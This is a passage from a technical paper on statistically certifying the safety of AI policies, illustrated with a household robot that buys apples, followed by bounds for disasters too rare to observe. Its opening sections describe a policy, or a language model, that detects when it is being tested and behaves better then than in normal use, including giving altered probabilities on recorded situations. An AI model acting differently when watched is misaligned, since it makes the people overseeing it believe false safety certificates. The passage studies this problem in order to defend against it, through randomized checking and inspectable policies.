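Direct trials have a different weakness, because a policy can depend on anything the robot observes, including signs that someone is checking. Suppose the robot walks or takes the bus with equal probability, buys one pack whenever someone in the household is counting apples, and buys two packs otherwise. It averages 2.5 apples in the trials, where someone is counting, and 5 in use. More trials narrow the interval, but it stays centred on 2.5. The robot needn't intend to deceive anyone, since training may have rewarded it for behaving well in situations that look like tests.

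The certificate of Chittepu and colleagues holds only for the kinds of prompts in their safety test. Language models can sometimes tell an evaluation from ordinary use. If a chatbot recognizes the test prompts and answers them more carefully than others, the certificate can be wrong about how it behaves with users, even though it is valid for the test.

Old records do not necessarily avoid the problem. To compute importance weights, the household must query the candidate for its probability of taking each recorded action. If the candidate detects that a recorded situation is old, it may give different probabilities from those it would act on today.

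The best available reply is to remove the difference between test and use. The household can let the robot work normally and, after it comes home, decide at random whether to count that day's apples. If the robot can't predict the choice, the counted trips are a fair sample of all trips, and a confidence sequence can track the average for as long as the robot is in use. But the household then discovers a bad policy only after using it, and learns nothing about situations that haven't come up yet, such as the first day nobody is at home.

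Algorithm 1 does not have this weakness in its basic form. It calculates action probabilities from the target and the feasibility intervals, using a formula that the household can inspect and that does not depend on whether the agent is being watched. If a neural network supplies the reference policies, however, the household can no longer tell by inspection how they will behave, so it cannot rule out that they behave differently when the agent is not being watched.

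### Disasters too rare to observe

Suppose a disaster happens with probability p on each trip, independently of other trips. The chance of seeing none in n trips is (1 − p)ⁿ. With no disasters on record, the household can rule out every p for which this chance is below δ. For small p, the upper bound is approximately

ln(1/δ) / n,

or about 3/n for δ = 0.05. Priye and colleagues derive the same condition for their certificates: if even a sample without errors is too likely under the forbidden error rate, no result can earn a certificate.

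To certify a rate of at most one in a million, the household needs about three million trips without a disaster, which takes about 8,200 years at one trip a day. A single disaster raises the requirement to about 4.7 million trips. The robot also has to be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true rate is one in two million, the chance of three million trips without a disaster is only 22%. At one in ten million, it is 74%.

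A sharper inequality can't fix this, because a robot that causes a disaster once in a million trips will usually have none in its first hundred thousand, just like a robot that never causes one. To tell them apart, the household needs evidence beyond the record of those trips.

One source is a trusted policy that many robots have already used. If 10,000 robots have each made 1,000 trips without a disaster, the upper bound on that policy's disaster rate is three in ten million trips. If a new policy makes no episode more than three times as likely as the trusted policy does, its upper bound is nine in ten million. This requires the trips to be independent, which they would not be if all the robots shared a software fault.

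The other source is knowledge of how disasters come about. Suppose a disaster requires two safeguards to fail on the same trip. The household can certify that each fails at most once in a thousand trips by testing each about 3,700 times without a failure, with δ split between the two. If the failures are independent, a disaster happens at most once in a million trips, and the household needed about 7,400 tests instead of three million. But the tests provide almost no evidence of independence, because joint failures are too rare to observe, so the household has to get it from a model of the safeguards. An exact guarantee can cover arbitrarily rare events because it also relies on a model, and a small error in the model can make it wrong by a large factor. For example, if one failure in a hundred of the first safeguard also disables the second, the true disaster rate can be about eleven in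 a million.
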